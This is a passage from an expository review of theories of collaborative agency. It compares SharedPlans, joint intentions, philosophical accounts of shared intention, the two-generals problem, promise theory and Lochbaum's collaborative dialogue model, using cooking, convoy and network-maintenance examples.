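5. She reconciles the two by dropping the potential intention. Her plan for the appetizer stays partial.
6. She forms a new potential intention, to make mushroom puffs. If she finds no conflict, it can become an actual intention.

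Kate's intention in the first step is only a potential one. A1 applies only to intentions that an agent has adopted, so she can consider spinach squares while she still intends that Dan succeed. If the axiom also ruled out conflicting potential intentions, she could not consider an option before knowing that it was compatible with everything else. An agent may also form potential intentions-that, which come from the need to fit the members' plans together, whereas potential intentions-to usually come from an agent's search for ways to do something it has already decided on.

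The axiom does not determine which of two conflicting intentions an agent must drop. Kate could choose to make the squares and stop intending that Dan be able to make lasagna, though they would then no longer have their SharedPlan in its present form. The choice looks obvious here because Dan has settled on his dish and Kate is only considering hers. It would be less obvious if they had agreed on both dishes before either remembered that there was only one pan. Each would then have to drop either their own dish or the intention that the other succeed. Both might give up their own dish, and the pan would go unused. To avoid this, they need a way to decide together, which the theory does not specify.

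Grosz and Kraus argue that Kate needs an intention about Dan's part specifically, because her general intention that the two of them make dinner would not keep the pan free for Dan. She could take it and reason that they would still make dinner, since Dan could make spaghetti. Combining the general intention with her belief that Dan intends to make lasagna could perhaps rule this out, but agents would then need a more complicated procedure for reconciling intentions.

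The same difficulty can arise one level down, depending on how the cooks describe Dan's part. The formal version of the dinner example calls his subaction "making the main course", and Kate intends that there be *some* recipe by which he can do it. If we read that intention literally, a spaghetti recipe also satisfies it. Her intention protects the lasagna pan only if their shared recipe specifies lasagna or the constraints on Dan's part require it. A designer who wants agents to protect each other's choices therefore has to be careful about how much detail the agents record about them.

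### When to consider helping

So far Kate has only kept out of Dan's way. Three further axioms give her reasons to do something for him. Each leads only to a potential intention, which she must still reconcile with her other intentions.

The first of these, A5, covers direct help. An agent G forms a potential intention to do α when

- G intends that *p* hold;
- G does not believe that *p* holds;
- G believes that it is able to do α, and that doing α would bring *p* about.

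Suppose Dan might not be able to cook because he has to collect his child from child care. Kate believes she could collect the child and he could then make the main course, so she considers going. If she believed he could manage without her help, the axiom would not apply. The second condition requires only that she *not believe* he can manage, which is weaker than believing he can't, so it holds even if she is unsure.

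A6 extends this to indirect help, where G's action would enable another agent or group to bring *p* about. If Kate isn't free to collect the child herself, she could ring Jon, who would then do it.

The third condition of A5 is stricter than the example suggests. It requires Kate to believe that collecting the child would be enough to make Dan able to cook, while Grosz and Kraus's discussion of the example refers more loosely to removing a possible roadblock. A designer would probably want the looser version. Most help makes success more likely without guaranteeing it, so an agent that followed the strict condition would rarely offer help.

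A5 and A6 don't account for cost, so an agent with many ways of helping would have to consider all of them, including absurdly costly ones, and reject most in deliberation. A7, the axiom for helping a partner in a SharedPlan, adds a test of whether help is worth its cost. It also drops the requirement that the helper doubt the partner's ability, so it covers jobs the partner could do alone, but at a lower cost with help. For example, Dan might fetch the ingredients for Kate's puffs, or chop an extra onion for her while chopping his own.

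The test compares what the group's action costs the *helper* in two situations. In both of them Kate makes the appetizer, but Dan helps in only one. He considers helping if

cost to Dan of the dinner without his help − cost to Dan of the dinner with his help > *econ*(cost to Dan of helping).

The function *econ* sets how large the saving must be relative to the effort. Suppose Dan measures cost in minutes. Dinner takes him 120 minutes if he leaves the onion to Kate and 112 if he chops it, because he spends less time waiting for her. Chopping it takes two minutes. If *econ* requires a saving of more than twice the effort, saving eight minutes is enough, since the threshold is four, and he considers chopping it. If *econ* requires more than five times the effort, he would have to save over ten minutes, so he carries on with his own onions.

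Dan still forms only a potential intention, because the test leaves out everything else he means to do that evening. Considering all his other commitments takes effort, so Grosz and Kraus think it sensible for him to do this only after he establishes that the help would be beneficial. He also has to believe that he can provide the help.

The test is rather selfish. Kate's saved effort counts only to the extent that it lowers Dan's costs, so if chopping the extra onion would spare her half an hour and him nothing, A7 gives him no reason to do it. Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that they chose this version because it was simpler, and that a more charitable helper would count other people's costs too. The test is also hard to compute, because Dan has to estimate how the whole dinner will go with and without his help. Kamar, Gal and Grosz later found, in *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative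 Planning* (2009), that agents using decision theory to decide whether to help did better than agents using purely axiomatic rules.

Employers can have reasons to help too. Dan has hired Tony to make the noodles and intends that Tony be able to make them, so Dan may offer to pick up the ingredients or find somewhere to hang the noodles to dry. Grosz and Kraus provide a separate axiom for such cases, because the costs Dan compares are those of an action he is doing for himself.

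### How an intention leads to a message

Speaking is an action, so the axioms for helping also give agents reasons to talk. An agent sends a message because it expects the message to help bring about something it intends. Grosz and Kraus therefore do not need a separate rule that partners must report to one another.

Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, gives a short version of the argument for reporting that a step is finished. If an agent intends that its team do a later step, and believes the team cannot do it unless all the members know the earlier one is complete, it has reason to tell them.

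Suppose Kate and Dan have baked a cake, which they will ice together once it has cooled. Kate has gone into the garden. Dan touches the cake and finds it cool.

1. Dan intends that he and Kate ice the cake.
2. He believes that they cannot start until she also knows it is cool.
3. As things stand, he therefore does not believe that they will ice it.
4. He believes that he can call her, and that once she knows, the two of them will be able to do the icing.
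5. By A6, he forms a potential intention to call her. If it conflicts with nothing else, he calls.

A6 is the relevant axiom because Dan's call only puts the pair in a position to ice the cake.

On this account, what an agent says depends on what its partners need. Tambe describes simulated scout helicopters that report that they have finished scouting and give the enemy's coordinates, which the rest of the company needs to choose good attacking positions. He notes that the axioms for intending-that could also yield this message. The drawback is that each message requires some reasoning about how the team's actions depend on each other. Under the rival theory of joint intentions, an agent reports the end of a team action because the joint commitment requires it, and doesn't need to work out who will use the information.

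Grosz and Kraus apply the same reasoning to bad news. Suppose Dan's sauce burns and he gives up on the main course, but Kate doesn't know. Dan still intends that they make dinner, but he no longer believes they will. If he thinks telling her would help, perhaps because she could make something else, he has reason to tell her. An agent that notices a clash over a resource has a similar reason to speak. It should consider everything it can do to prevent the clash, and telling the other agent and discussing it is usually the most useful option.

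This argument works only while Dan still intends that they make dinner. If he decides to go to the cinema instead and drops that intention too, it no longer gives him a reason to ring Kate. He might have another reason, such as wanting her to cook with him again and believing that she won't if he disappears without a word. Grosz and Kraus remark that some people explain themselves when they opt out and others don't, and that designers can build agents of either kind.

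Because of this flexibility, Kate may not get a message when she needs one most, which is when Dan has abandoned the whole dinner. While he is still committed, a missed message may waste some of her work, but he is at least trying to get dinner made. Once he has given up, she may go on making puffs for a meal that has no main course, and whether she finds out depends on his intentions about things other than this dinner. To guarantee that she finds out, a designer has to add something to the axioms.

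### The mushrooms nobody mentioned

A1 applies only when an agent *believes* that two intentions conflict. Suppose Kate plans to use all the mushrooms in the house for her puffs, and Dan's lasagna recipe also calls for mushrooms. She knows he is making lasagna but doesn't know what goes in it. Her intention to make the puffs conflicts with her intention that he be able to make the lasagna, but she can hold both without violating A1.

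Kate can also believe there is a conflict when there is none. If she thinks Dan needs the lasagna pan when he is actually going to use a roasting tin, axiom A1 still requires her to give up either the spinach squares or her intention about his lasagna, because it depends on what she believes.

Agents can miss conflicts because the theory allows partial plans and does not require partners to know each other's recipes. Grosz and Kraus see only two ways for agents to be sure of detecting every conflict, and they consider both impractical.

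Each agent could work out every way its partners might do their parts and every resource they might use. This would take a lot of computation and leave the agent free to do very little. A lasagna might contain mushrooms, spinach or aubergine, so Kate would have to avoid all three in case Dan wanted one of them.

Alternatively, the agents could keep telling each other the full details of every recipe they and their subgroups were using. This would take an enormous amount of communication, much of it useless, as most of what Dan does to his sauce has no bearing on a mushroom puff.

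Grosz and Kraus therefore require agents to share very little about their recipes and leave it to designers to require more. They conjecture that the right amount depends partly on the type of task. In some domains it may be enough for recipes to list the resources that agents are likely to compete for, so Dan's recipe would mention the pan and the mushrooms but not the salt. Designers will also want to put more constraints into the recipes, and into the procedures agents use to fill in their plans, when an unforeseen conflict would have serious consequences.

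This is a reasonable position for a general theory, since no single rule would suit both a kitchen and a space station. But it means that intending-that offers less protection than it first seems to, because the axioms specify what Kate must do once she knows about a conflict, but not what she must find out. The two cooks have two chances to notice the conflict, because Dan also intends that Kate be able to make her appetizer. If she mentions that she is using up the mushrooms, he can recognise the clash and has reason to say so. The conflict stays hidden only if neither of them knows enough about the other's dish.

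### Changing what the group intends

The 1996 axioms deal mainly with what an intention-that requires of an agent at a given moment. As a plan develops, the intention must develop too. "That we make dinner" may become "that we make dinner at Dan's house at seven", and the cooks can have problems if they fill in the details separately.

In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger describe a later refinement of the theory that addresses this. It adds a process for intentions-that, called cultivation, which is the counterpart of means-ends reasoning for intentions-to. Cultivating an intention-that leads to decisions about, for example, which recipe to use, who will do each part, when, and with which resources. Group members must be committed to making these decisions together.

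Grosz and Hunsberger add a restriction on how members may change their intentions that the group do something. Suppose two people intend that they make dinner together tonight. If one decides to hold it at Martha's house and the other at Larry's, they no longer intend the same thing, though neither has abandoned the dinner. To prevent this, members may update such intentions only in accordance with decisions of the whole group, not those of an individual or subgroup.

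Kate and Dan could also protect the pan by deciding together that the lasagna gets it from seven until eight. Each would then have to include this in the intention that they cook dinner. Using the pan for spinach squares at half past seven would conflict with something Kate explicitly intends, even if she didn't know that lasagna recipes call for such a pan. She also couldn't excuse herself by pointing out that Dan might make spaghetti.

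The restriction does not apply to what an agent intends to do by itself. Once the group has assigned Dan the lasagna, Grosz and Hunsberger treat him as the only relevant decision maker for it. He can switch to a recipe with mushrooms at the last minute without asking Kate, and unless he knows about the puffs, he has no particular reason to mention the change.

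## Driving in convoy: joint intentions and the demand for mutual belief

Dan can abandon dinner without telling Kate because the SharedPlans axioms don't require him to report it. In the rival theory of joint intentions, that duty is part of acting together. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) introduces the theory by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time, and signs and traffic rules coordinate them, but nobody would call them a team. When some of them decide to drive somewhere as a convoy, they seem to act more like a single agent with aims of its own.

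### Two considerate drivers

Levesque and colleagues ask what would go wrong if a convoy depended on individual intentions alone. Suppose Ada drives ahead to lead Ben until he knows his way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe this. Levesque and colleagues say this is essentially the early account of Grosz and Sidner, and of the philosophers Tuomela and Miller.

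Suppose Ada realises that she doesn't know where Ben lives. A rational agent gives up a goal it believes it cannot reach, so she drops this one, and nothing in the agreement stops her from speeding away and leaving Ben puzzled. Or suppose Ben recognises a street near his house. His goal is met, so he pulls over to enjoy the scenery, regardless of what Ada thinks.

The convoy can fail even if neither of them behaves like this. If Ben's car develops a fault and he pulls over, Ada might conclude that he now knows the way and drive on. Ben may foresee this and be afraid to stop. Ada may be prepared to wait for him, but that doesn't help Ben unless he believes it, and the same doubt can arise at every further level of belief. The convoy can break up simply because each driver thinks the other might have privately decided it was over.

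### The joint persistent goal

The theory starts from a single agent. An agent has a *persistent goal* that *p* when it believes *p* is false, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that its reason *q* for wanting *p* no longer holds.

The obvious extension of this to two agents, replacing belief with mutual belief throughout, fails as soon as one agent learns something privately, as Henry Kautz pointed out to Levesque and colleagues. If Ada alone discovers that *p* is impossible, she must drop the goal, so the two no longer share it. But the definition required them to share it until they *mutually* believed *p* was impossible, which they don't yet, so by this definition they never had a joint goal at all. Letting them drop the goal whenever mutual belief lapsed would be no better, since any uncertainty about the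 other driver would then end the agreement.

Levesque and colleagues therefore require something weaker of each member. Agent *x* has a *weak achievement goal* that *p*, relative to a partner *y*, when one of these holds:

1. *x* does not believe that *p* is true, and wants it to become true;
2. *x* believes that *p* is true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually;
3. *x* believes that *p* will never be true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually.

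Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* adds a fourth case, in which *x* believes that the reason *q* no longer holds and wants the two agents to mutually believe this.

Two agents have a *joint persistent goal* that *p*, relative to *q*, when

1. they mutually believe that *p* is currently false;
2. they mutually believe that they both want *p* to become true;
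3. until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds, they mutually believe that each of them has *p* as a weak achievement goal.

Because of the third clause, Ben can't assume that Ada is still trying to lead him home. He can only count on her either trying to lead him or trying to let him know why she is no longer doing so.

It follows that each driver also has *p* as an ordinary persistent goal. As long as Ada does not believe that the drive is finished or hopeless, only the first of the original three cases can apply to her, so she must still want to lead Ben home, even if she suspects that he has given up.

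Suppose instead that Ben recognises his street.

1. He believes that the goal has been achieved, so he no longer has it as something to bring about. The joint persistent goal ends, since it requires both drivers to have the individual one.
2. Ada doesn't know yet, so they do not mutually believe that it has been achieved. Ben's weak achievement goal therefore continues.
3. Of the cases in the definition, only the second now fits him. He wants the two of them to believe mutually that he knows his way.
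4. As long as he doesn't change his mind about knowing the way, he keeps this new goal until they do believe it mutually. He therefore has a reason to signal.

When Ada finds that she cannot lead him, the same argument applies, using the third case, and she must make her inability mutually believed. In both situations the joint commitment has ended but leaves an individual commitment to report. Levesque and colleagues think this explains why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables. A party to a contract has to be able to show the other that the work is done, so it would be strange to contract with someone merely to think about something.

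A *joint intention* is agents' joint persistent goal to have done an action while mutually believing throughout that they were doing it. It should lead them to signal at the start, for example by saying "Ready", and to give small confirmations along the way. It does not commit either agent to its own part independently of the other's. If two people mean to lift a piano and one of them can't, the other may refuse to lift at all. In SharedPlans, by contrast, an agent that has taken on a subaction must itself intend to do it.

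Ada takes a risk if she keeps leading when Ben may already have turned off. Levesque and colleagues give two reasons for accepting it. Ada knows that Ben is committed to telling her if she is wasting her time, and no convoy would last if both drivers quit at the first doubt. Levesque and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each choose what is best individually and end up with a result neither wants.

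### A duty to report or a reason to report

In SharedPlans, each message has to come from something the sender still intends, which makes the convoy an awkward case. Ben intends that they drive in convoy until he knows his way, and once he does, that intention is satisfied. The axioms for helping only concern things an agent does not yet believe to be true, so they give him no reason to signal. Tambe could derive a report that a step was finished because the team had a later step to do, but the convoy has no later step. Ben will signal only if he has another intention, for example that Ada not drive further than she needs to.

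Grosz and Kraus describe the reporting requirement in joint intentions as strong and rigid. They want agents to be free to drop an intention for various reasons, including a shortage of resources, and to treat telling the partner as one option among others. The table shows the difference for the convoy.

| What happens | Under a joint persistent goal | Under a SharedPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Ben finds that he knows the way | He must make this mutually believed | He tells Ada if something else he intends gives him reason to |
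| Ada finds that she cannot lead him | She must make this mutually believed | She tells Ben if she thinks it will help with something she still intends, such as his getting home |
| Ada would rather go to the beach | She may leave only if this makes *q* false, and must then make that mutually believed | She may drop the intention, with or without telling him |
| Ada merely suspects that Ben has turned off | She keeps leading | No specific rule applies |

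A designer who must prevent agents from leaving silently will prefer the duty to report, because it doesn't depend on an agent's other goals. But the agent must report even when its partner has no use for the news, so Tambe's STEAM system later added a rule for when a message is worth sending.

Joint intentions also cover less of teamwork than SharedPlans do. Grosz and Kraus complain that Cohen, Levesque and Nunes don't consider how a team selects a recipe or divides up the subactions. Ada and Ben's commitment determines when the convoy may end, but not how they should choose a route.

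### Is there such a thing as "we intend"?

Philosophers had been arguing about the related question of whether acting together requires a special kind of intention. Grosz and Hunsberger divide the answers into two groups. On the *singular stance*, only an individual can have an intention, although she may intend that a group do something. On the *plural stance*, collective action requires a separate category of intention whose subject is "we".

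Searle takes the plural stance, and his best argument is an example retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality*. People sitting on the grass all run for the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each intends, independently of the others, to reach it. In a second scene, actors make exactly the same movements as part of a play. Searle holds that the actors have an intention of the form "we intend", from which their individual intentions derive. He does not think intentions of the form "I intend" could add up to this, even with mutual beliefs. He considers the capacity for such "we intend" intentions biologically primitive.

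He still locates every intention in an individual brain. A brain in a vat could have a we-intention if it falsely believed it had companions. This keeps group minds out of the theory, but it makes coordination hard to explain. If each actor had a we-intention but none knew that the others did, they would act together only by accident.

Bratman answers that ordinary intentions are enough if they have the right content and are connected in the right way. Two people share an intention to wash the dishes when each intends *that they* wash the dishes, each intends that they do so because of both intentions and through subplans that mesh, and all this is common knowledge between them. Subplans can differ and still mesh, as when one person insists on a particular brand of detergent and the other only cares that the water is hot. If each insists on a different brand, they don't share an intention,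 even if their disagreement is common knowledge.

This seems a good answer to the rain example. The people on the grass each intend "that I reach the shelter", and none of them intends "that we put on this scene". Searle's example shows that intentions of the first kind don't add up to collective action, but it doesn't show that intentions of the second kind would also fail. Bratman's account also has the advantage of using only what a theory of individual planning already needs.

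Gilbert thinks both of them leave out what the participants owe each other. In her account, people who act together have made a joint commitment to "intend as a body", and their shares in it are not personal commitments and don't require any. Her evidence is that if a football player doesn't do his part in a pass the team has agreed on, his teammates have a right to rebuke him. They wouldn't have that right if collective intentions created no obligations. By contrast, it would be odd to rebuke someone merely for changing his mind about a plan of his own.

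Bratman denies that shared intention needs an agreement or a promise. He borrows Hume's example of two people who row a boat together without promising each other anything. A promise isn't enough either, since someone may promise to wash the dishes without intending to. But if one of Hume's rowers stopped in the middle of the lake, the other would surely feel entitled to complain, and Gilbert's account explains that complaint more directly than Bratman's.

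Tuomela also bases we-intentions on agreement. He describes them as social intentions that oblige the participants to adopt certain further intentions. His best argument may be that what people intend as members of a group can conflict with what they intend as private persons. Dan might intend, as one of the two cooks, to stay until the dessert is finished, but privately intend to slip away early. Tuomela calls these the we-mode and the I-mode, and holds that the we-mode does not reduce to the I-mode. A defender of the singular stance could reply that Dan simply has two incompatible intentions, one of which is about the group.

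The joint persistent goal falls between the two stances. Levesque and colleagues define it entirely through what individuals believe and want, but the weak achievement goal isn't an ordinary intention. For this kind of reason, Grosz and Hunsberger class computational theories that use joint intentions with the plural stance. The drivers' duty to report is only a goal that each driver is bound to have, though it resembles one of Gilbert's obligations. The formalism gives Ada no right to complain if Ben lacks that goal.

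### How SharedPlans answer the philosophers

Grosz and Kraus take the singular stance and claim that their theory meets all of Searle's criteria without his special attitude. They rely on intentions-that and on the context attached to every intention. The context of an actor's intention to run would be the intention that the company perform the scene, while someone caught in the rain would run to stay dry. The two cases would then differ in what each individual has in mind.

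Bratman had also listed three marks of shared cooperative activity. The participants respond to one another's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other. He argued that the first two lead them to form subplans that mesh. Grosz and Kraus match each of these to a part of their theory.

- **Meshing subplans and responsiveness of intentions** come from each member's intentions that the others be able to do their parts, together with the axiom against conflicting intentions.
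- **Responsiveness in action** is covered in part. After a failure the plan becomes partial again and the group can repair it, but Grosz and Kraus leave out the continual monitoring of what a partner is doing.
- **Commitment to the joint activity** is the clause by which each member intends that the group do the action.
- **Mutual support** comes from intentions-that and the axioms for helping.

The first of these claims is too strong. Grosz and Kraus write that their axioms ensure meshing subplans, but the axiom against conflict covers only conflicts an agent knows about. Kate's plan for mushroom puffs didn't mesh with Dan's plan for lasagna, though neither cook had violated an axiom.

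Grosz and Hunsberger also want to account for the obligations that Gilbert and Tuomela emphasise. Their model, the coordinated cultivation of SharedPlans, combines two constraints. The common-content constraint requires the members' intentions about the group's activity to have the same content at any moment. The coordinated-cultivation requirement forbids members to change these intentions unless the whole group decides to, which keeps the contents the same as the plan develops.

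An individual who intends something is committed to working out the details. Members of a group can't settle the group's details alone, so their commitment becomes one to take part in deciding together. Grosz and Hunsberger distinguish two aspects of a group decision. The social aspect is a fact the members establish by some convention, such as saying "agreed" and shaking hands, and the mental aspect is the set of intentions they then adopt or revise.

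Obligations connect a group's decisions to its members' intentions. When a group decides to collaborate, each member becomes obliged to intend that the group do the action. When the group picks a time or a recipe, all members must revise that intention to match. When it gives a task to one member, that member must intend to do it and the others must intend that she be able to.

This resolves much of the disagreement between the two sides. The intentions are ordinary ones held by individuals, as Bratman wants, and the model also accommodates his rowers because it doesn't require an initial agreement. The obligations that Gilbert and Tuomela want come from the group's decisions. If dropping an intention counts as changing it, the model also rules out Dan's silent departure for the cinema. But the model assumes that group decisions create obligations. Gilbert could fairly ask why they do, and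 whether an obligation to update one's intentions gives anyone else the right to complain.

### Two generals

Most of these theories require mutual belief at some point. Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach it, but a well-known result shows this is a large assumption. Halpern and Moses analysed the problem in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990).

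Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will be destroyed. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Each general acts only on what he knew at the start, the time, and the messages he has received. If no messenger ever gets through, neither attacks. They want a procedure that guarantees neither ever attacks alone.

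They will never attack under any such procedure, no matter how many messages get through. The proof is by induction on the number of delivered messages.

**No messages delivered.** Neither general attacks, by assumption.

**From *n* to *n* + 1.** Suppose that neither general attacks in any case where exactly *n* messages get through. Take a case where *n* + 1 get through, and call the general who sent the last one the sender. Imagine that the enemy instead captures that last messenger and any who set out later. The sender receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell the cases apart and must act the same way. Only *n* messages get through in the imagined case, so he doesn't attack there, and therefore he doesn't attack in the original case either. The procedure guarantees that neither general attacks alone, so the other general doesn't attack either.

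The same argument applies to common knowledge, which is like mutual belief but with knowledge at every level, if "they have common knowledge that a message got through" takes the place of "they attack". They can't have this common knowledge when no message has been delivered, because it would be false that one got through. If they had it after *n* + 1 messages, the sender of the last one would know that they had it. But for all he knows, that message was lost, and in that case they don't have it. So each delivered message can add a level of knowledge, but no number of messages gives them every level.

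Suppose Ada and Ben are driving in convoy, out of sight of each other, with a radio that sometimes fails, and neither believes anything without a guarantee. Ben radios that he knows his way. Ada acknowledges, he acknowledges her acknowledgement, and so on. Because any message might be lost, they would never reach mutual belief, and their duty, which lasts until they do, would never end. Levesque and colleagues allow a possible solution, because the reason *q* could include an expiry time. If the drivers agree before setting off that the convoy ends at nine whatever happens, and can trust their clocks, they need no message to end it.

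### Getting by without a guarantee

One reply is to make the channel reliable. Smith and Cohen show that a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint persistent goal if the agents mutually know that both took place. They also show that if the network functions, channels are reliable and the speaker is sincere, agents who mutually know that she asserted something also mutually know that she believed it. But guaranteed delivery is not enough if a message may take any length of time, because the sender never knows whether it has arrived yet. If both agents know that every message arrives within five minutes, and their clocks agree, then a message marked "sent at 7:00" can be mutual knowledge by 7:05 without any acknowledgement.

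Agents can also reach mutual belief without messages by observing something together. If a pan falls on the kitchen floor in front of Kate and Dan, each sees it and sees the other seeing it. Levesque and colleagues allow for this, noting that agents usually communicate to reach mutual belief unless they are already co-present. Clark and Marshall similarly argued that people don't need to check the endless levels of mutual belief one at a time if they can infer them all from being present at the same event and paying attention to it. This works well for cooks and for drivers who stop at the same petrol station, but it is harder for programs on different machines.

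A third reply is that beliefs, unlike knowledge, can be false, so two agents can mutually believe that a message arrived if both assume that messages arrive unless something suggests otherwise. People seem to do this all the time. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, and one general will then attack alone, so this approach is suitable only where that error is tolerable or there is time to correct it.

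The last reply replaces certainty with a high probability at every level. Monderer and Samet developed this idea as common *p*-belief in 1989. Suppose both generals know that the enemy captures one messenger in a hundred. The first sends a single order to attack and asks for no reply. If it arrives, the second general is certain that it did, and the first is 99 percent sure. The first is also at least 99 percent sure that the second is certain, the second is certain that the first is 99 percent sure, and their confidence is at least 99 percent at every higher level. If the first attacks whenever he has sent the order, and the second whenever he receives it, the first will attack alone one time in a hundred. This is consistent with the proof because the generals no longer require a guarantee that they will attack together.

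More acknowledgements could make things worse. Suppose the generals acknowledge every message automatically until a messenger is lost. If a general gets no reply, either his own message was lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or it arrived and the reply was lost, which had a 0.99 percent chance. He should therefore think his last message is slightly more likely to have been lost than to have arrived.

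High probability would be enough for most convoys and kitchens. But using it in SharedPlans or joint intentions would require changing definitions that treat belief as all-or-nothing, and small doubts would add up over the many steps of a recipe.

### Acting together without mutual belief

Another response is to deny that joint action needs mutual belief, as Ludwig (2007) does in *Collective Intentional Behavior from the Standpoint of Semantics*. He analyses sentences such as "we built a boat". On the reading where the people built one boat together, he takes the sentence to mean that there was a single event of which each of them was an agent. This involves no group agent, and for the building to be intentional, each must intend that they do it together. The analysis does not imply any condition on what they believe about each other.

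Ludwig's best example is a missile silo that has survived a nuclear strike. To launch the missile, three isolated operators must each enter a code and turn a key. The strike has cut their communications, and each has reason to think that the others are probably dead. All three still intend that they launch the missile. Each does his part in the hope that the others are there, and the missile launches. Ludwig concludes that they launched it together, intentionally, although none of them believed that the others would do their parts.

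The example is convincing about what "joint action" means, but it is less useful to a designer. The operators could manage without mutual belief only because somebody had fixed their roles and the procedure in advance. Ada and Ben have to react to events that no procedure covers, and their convoy fails when they guess wrongly about each other. Mutual belief may therefore help agents act together reliably, even if joint action doesn't require it.

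In *Group Intentions*, Singh (1990) objects to reducing social structure to what members believe about one another. Mutual belief takes a lot of computation and communication, and he points out that it is impossible to establish where channels are unreliable or delays have no limit, unless the agents adopt special conventions. It also treats all members alike, which makes groups look more uniform than they are. The UN Security Council intends to censure a country only if a majority is in favour and none of the five permanent members objects. An army may include drafted pacifists and enemy spies without much effect on what the army intends. In a large company, most employees don't know who most of the others are.

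Singh also considers a group with only one member. The group's intention should be that member's intention, but the theories he criticises turn it into an intention plus an endless series of beliefs about having it. Levesque and colleagues prove that a joint persistent goal reduces to an ordinary one when both agents are the same. But they assume that agents have perfect insight into their own beliefs and goals, and Singh's objection is that such theories describe a perfectly introspective intention rather than a simple one.

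He proposes to describe a group's intentions through the strategies its members follow and the ways they interact. This suits armies and bureaucracies better than mutual belief does. Some of his criticism no longer applies to SharedPlans, which since 1993 has allowed groups within groups and has not required everyone to know every recipe. He also presents his theory as a way to describe agents, not as something for them to reason with. An observer can use it to work out what the Security Council intends, but Ben can't use it to decide what to do when he recognises his street.

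Promise theory starts from what each agent declares about itself. It dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, a system in which autonomous software agents maintain computers in data centres. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026), by the theory's originator, reviews it for today's human and machine agents. An intention becomes a promise when an agent shares it with others, and the basic rule is that "no agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself."

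Cooperation then requires one agent to promise something and another to promise to accept it. If the two promises don't match exactly, only the part they share has any effect. Burgess uses the term "imposition" for trying to make another agent accept something without these promises, like throwing someone a ball without warning. He thinks impositions are generally ineffective.

In a convoy, Ada could promise to lead and Ben to follow. Ben could also promise to flash his lights if he recognises the way, and Ada to watch for them. Neither could promise that *they* will drive in convoy, since that depends on both. The rule need not prevent Kate from looking after Dan's lasagna, because she can promise to leave the pan free, which depends only on her.

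Burgess's account differs most sharply from joint intentions in what happens when a promise fails. Under a joint persistent goal, the agent that learns something has a duty to tell its partner. Under what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, the receiver has the final say over the outcome and is responsible for depending on the sender, so if Ada never signals that she is lost, Ben should have brought a map. Burgess treats moral blame as an assessment that people make outside the formal theory, so the theory does not include Gilbert's right to rebuke.

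This removes the need for mutual belief by giving up the guarantee it was supposed to provide. The generals could promise each other to attack at dawn, but each would have to plan for the other not showing up. Such planning is sensible in a network where several machines supply the same service, since an agent can turn to another supplier when one fails. But a general usually has only one ally, and Burgess accepts that an agent with no alternative has in effect given up its independence by promising.

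## Conversation: how messages build a shared plan

Kate and Dan can settle who will whip the cream by saying "I'll do the cream" and "OK". The definition of a SharedPlan specifies what the two must believe and intend afterwards, but not how each forms those beliefs and intentions from the other's words. Grosz and Sidner proposed SharedPlans to explain conversation, and Lochbaum (1998) worked out much of the missing process in *A Collaborative Planning Model of Intentional Structure*. In her model, two people talking about a task have a partial SharedPlan, and the hearer of each utterance tries to work out what it would add to the plan.

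The addition may be a belief ("lasagna needs the big pan"), a step in the recipe ("we could start with a salad") or an intention ("I'll do the cream"). The speaker can only propose the addition, because a SharedPlan consists largely of attitudes that both partners must hold. When Kate says something, Dan reasons as follows.

1. He assumes they now mutually believe that Kate believes what she said.
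2. He works out how it relates to their plan. She may be opening a smaller plan within it, or indicating that the current plan is complete. Otherwise he takes her to be contributing to the current plan.
3. He decides whether he agrees. If he does, he signals this, perhaps just by carrying on, and assumes that the addition is now mutual. If he disagrees or can't see the point of the remark, he says so or asks.

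The first step establishes much less than the third. When Kate suggests a salad, she and Dan mutually believe that she thinks it belongs in the dinner, but they don't mutually believe that it does belong there until Dan has accepted it.

### What the partners need to find out

Lochbaum divides a conversation into segments and represents the purpose of each segment as an intention-that held by the speaker who opens it. That speaker intends that the two participants form a full SharedPlan for some action. The hearer keeps the unfinished plans on a stack, with the current one on top. A new segment makes sense if completing its plan would supply something that another plan on the stack still lacks.

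Often the partners lack knowledge. Grosz and Kraus's 1993 definitions of ability covered the physical constraints on an action but not what an agent has to know, so Lochbaum added two *knowledge preconditions*. Leaving out times, they are:

- **has.recipe(G, α, R):** either α is a basic-level action, which needs no recipe, or G believes that R is a recipe for α. If G is a group, its members must mutually believe this.
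- **id.params(G, α):** for each thing that α involves, G has a description that is good enough for doing α.

Whether a description identifies an object well enough depends on the action. To post a letter to John's house, one needs the address, but a visitor might manage with "the only yellow house on Cherry Street". Knowing a recipe is also independent of identifying the objects it calls for. Kate can know a cake recipe that calls for a tin without having a particular tin in mind.

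### Maintaining node39

Lochbaum's example is a conversation between a network manager and a colleague, the network presenter, about a computer called node39. Lochbaum follows the presenter's reasoning.

1. The manager remarks that they need to do some maintenance on node39. The presenter takes her to want the maintenance done and to believe that the two of them can do it together. By a default rule, he concludes that she intends them to form a full SharedPlan for it. He agrees, and they have a partial plan with no recipe.
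2. A full plan requires mutual belief in a recipe, so he asks how they should proceed. This opens a subsidiary plan whose goal is to make has.recipe true of the pair, and it goes on top of the stack.
3. She answers that they first need to divert the traffic to another node. To interpret this, he uses a recipe for *obtaining* recipes. One such recipe is to look in a manual, and another is for the partners to tell each other steps until they agree. Her answer fits the second. He then checks whether he also believes that diverting traffic could be part of the maintenance. He does, and his "Okay" makes the step mutual.
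4. He proposes replacing node39 with a higher-capacity switch, and she accepts. Believing that these two steps are enough, he says "Okay good". She doesn't object, so he takes the subsidiary plan off the stack and adds the recipe to the main plan.
5. She asks which nodes they could divert the traffic to. Diverting traffic involves a destination, and they haven't identified one, so id.params fails. He can therefore explain her question as opening another subsidiary plan, this time to get a suitable description of the destination.
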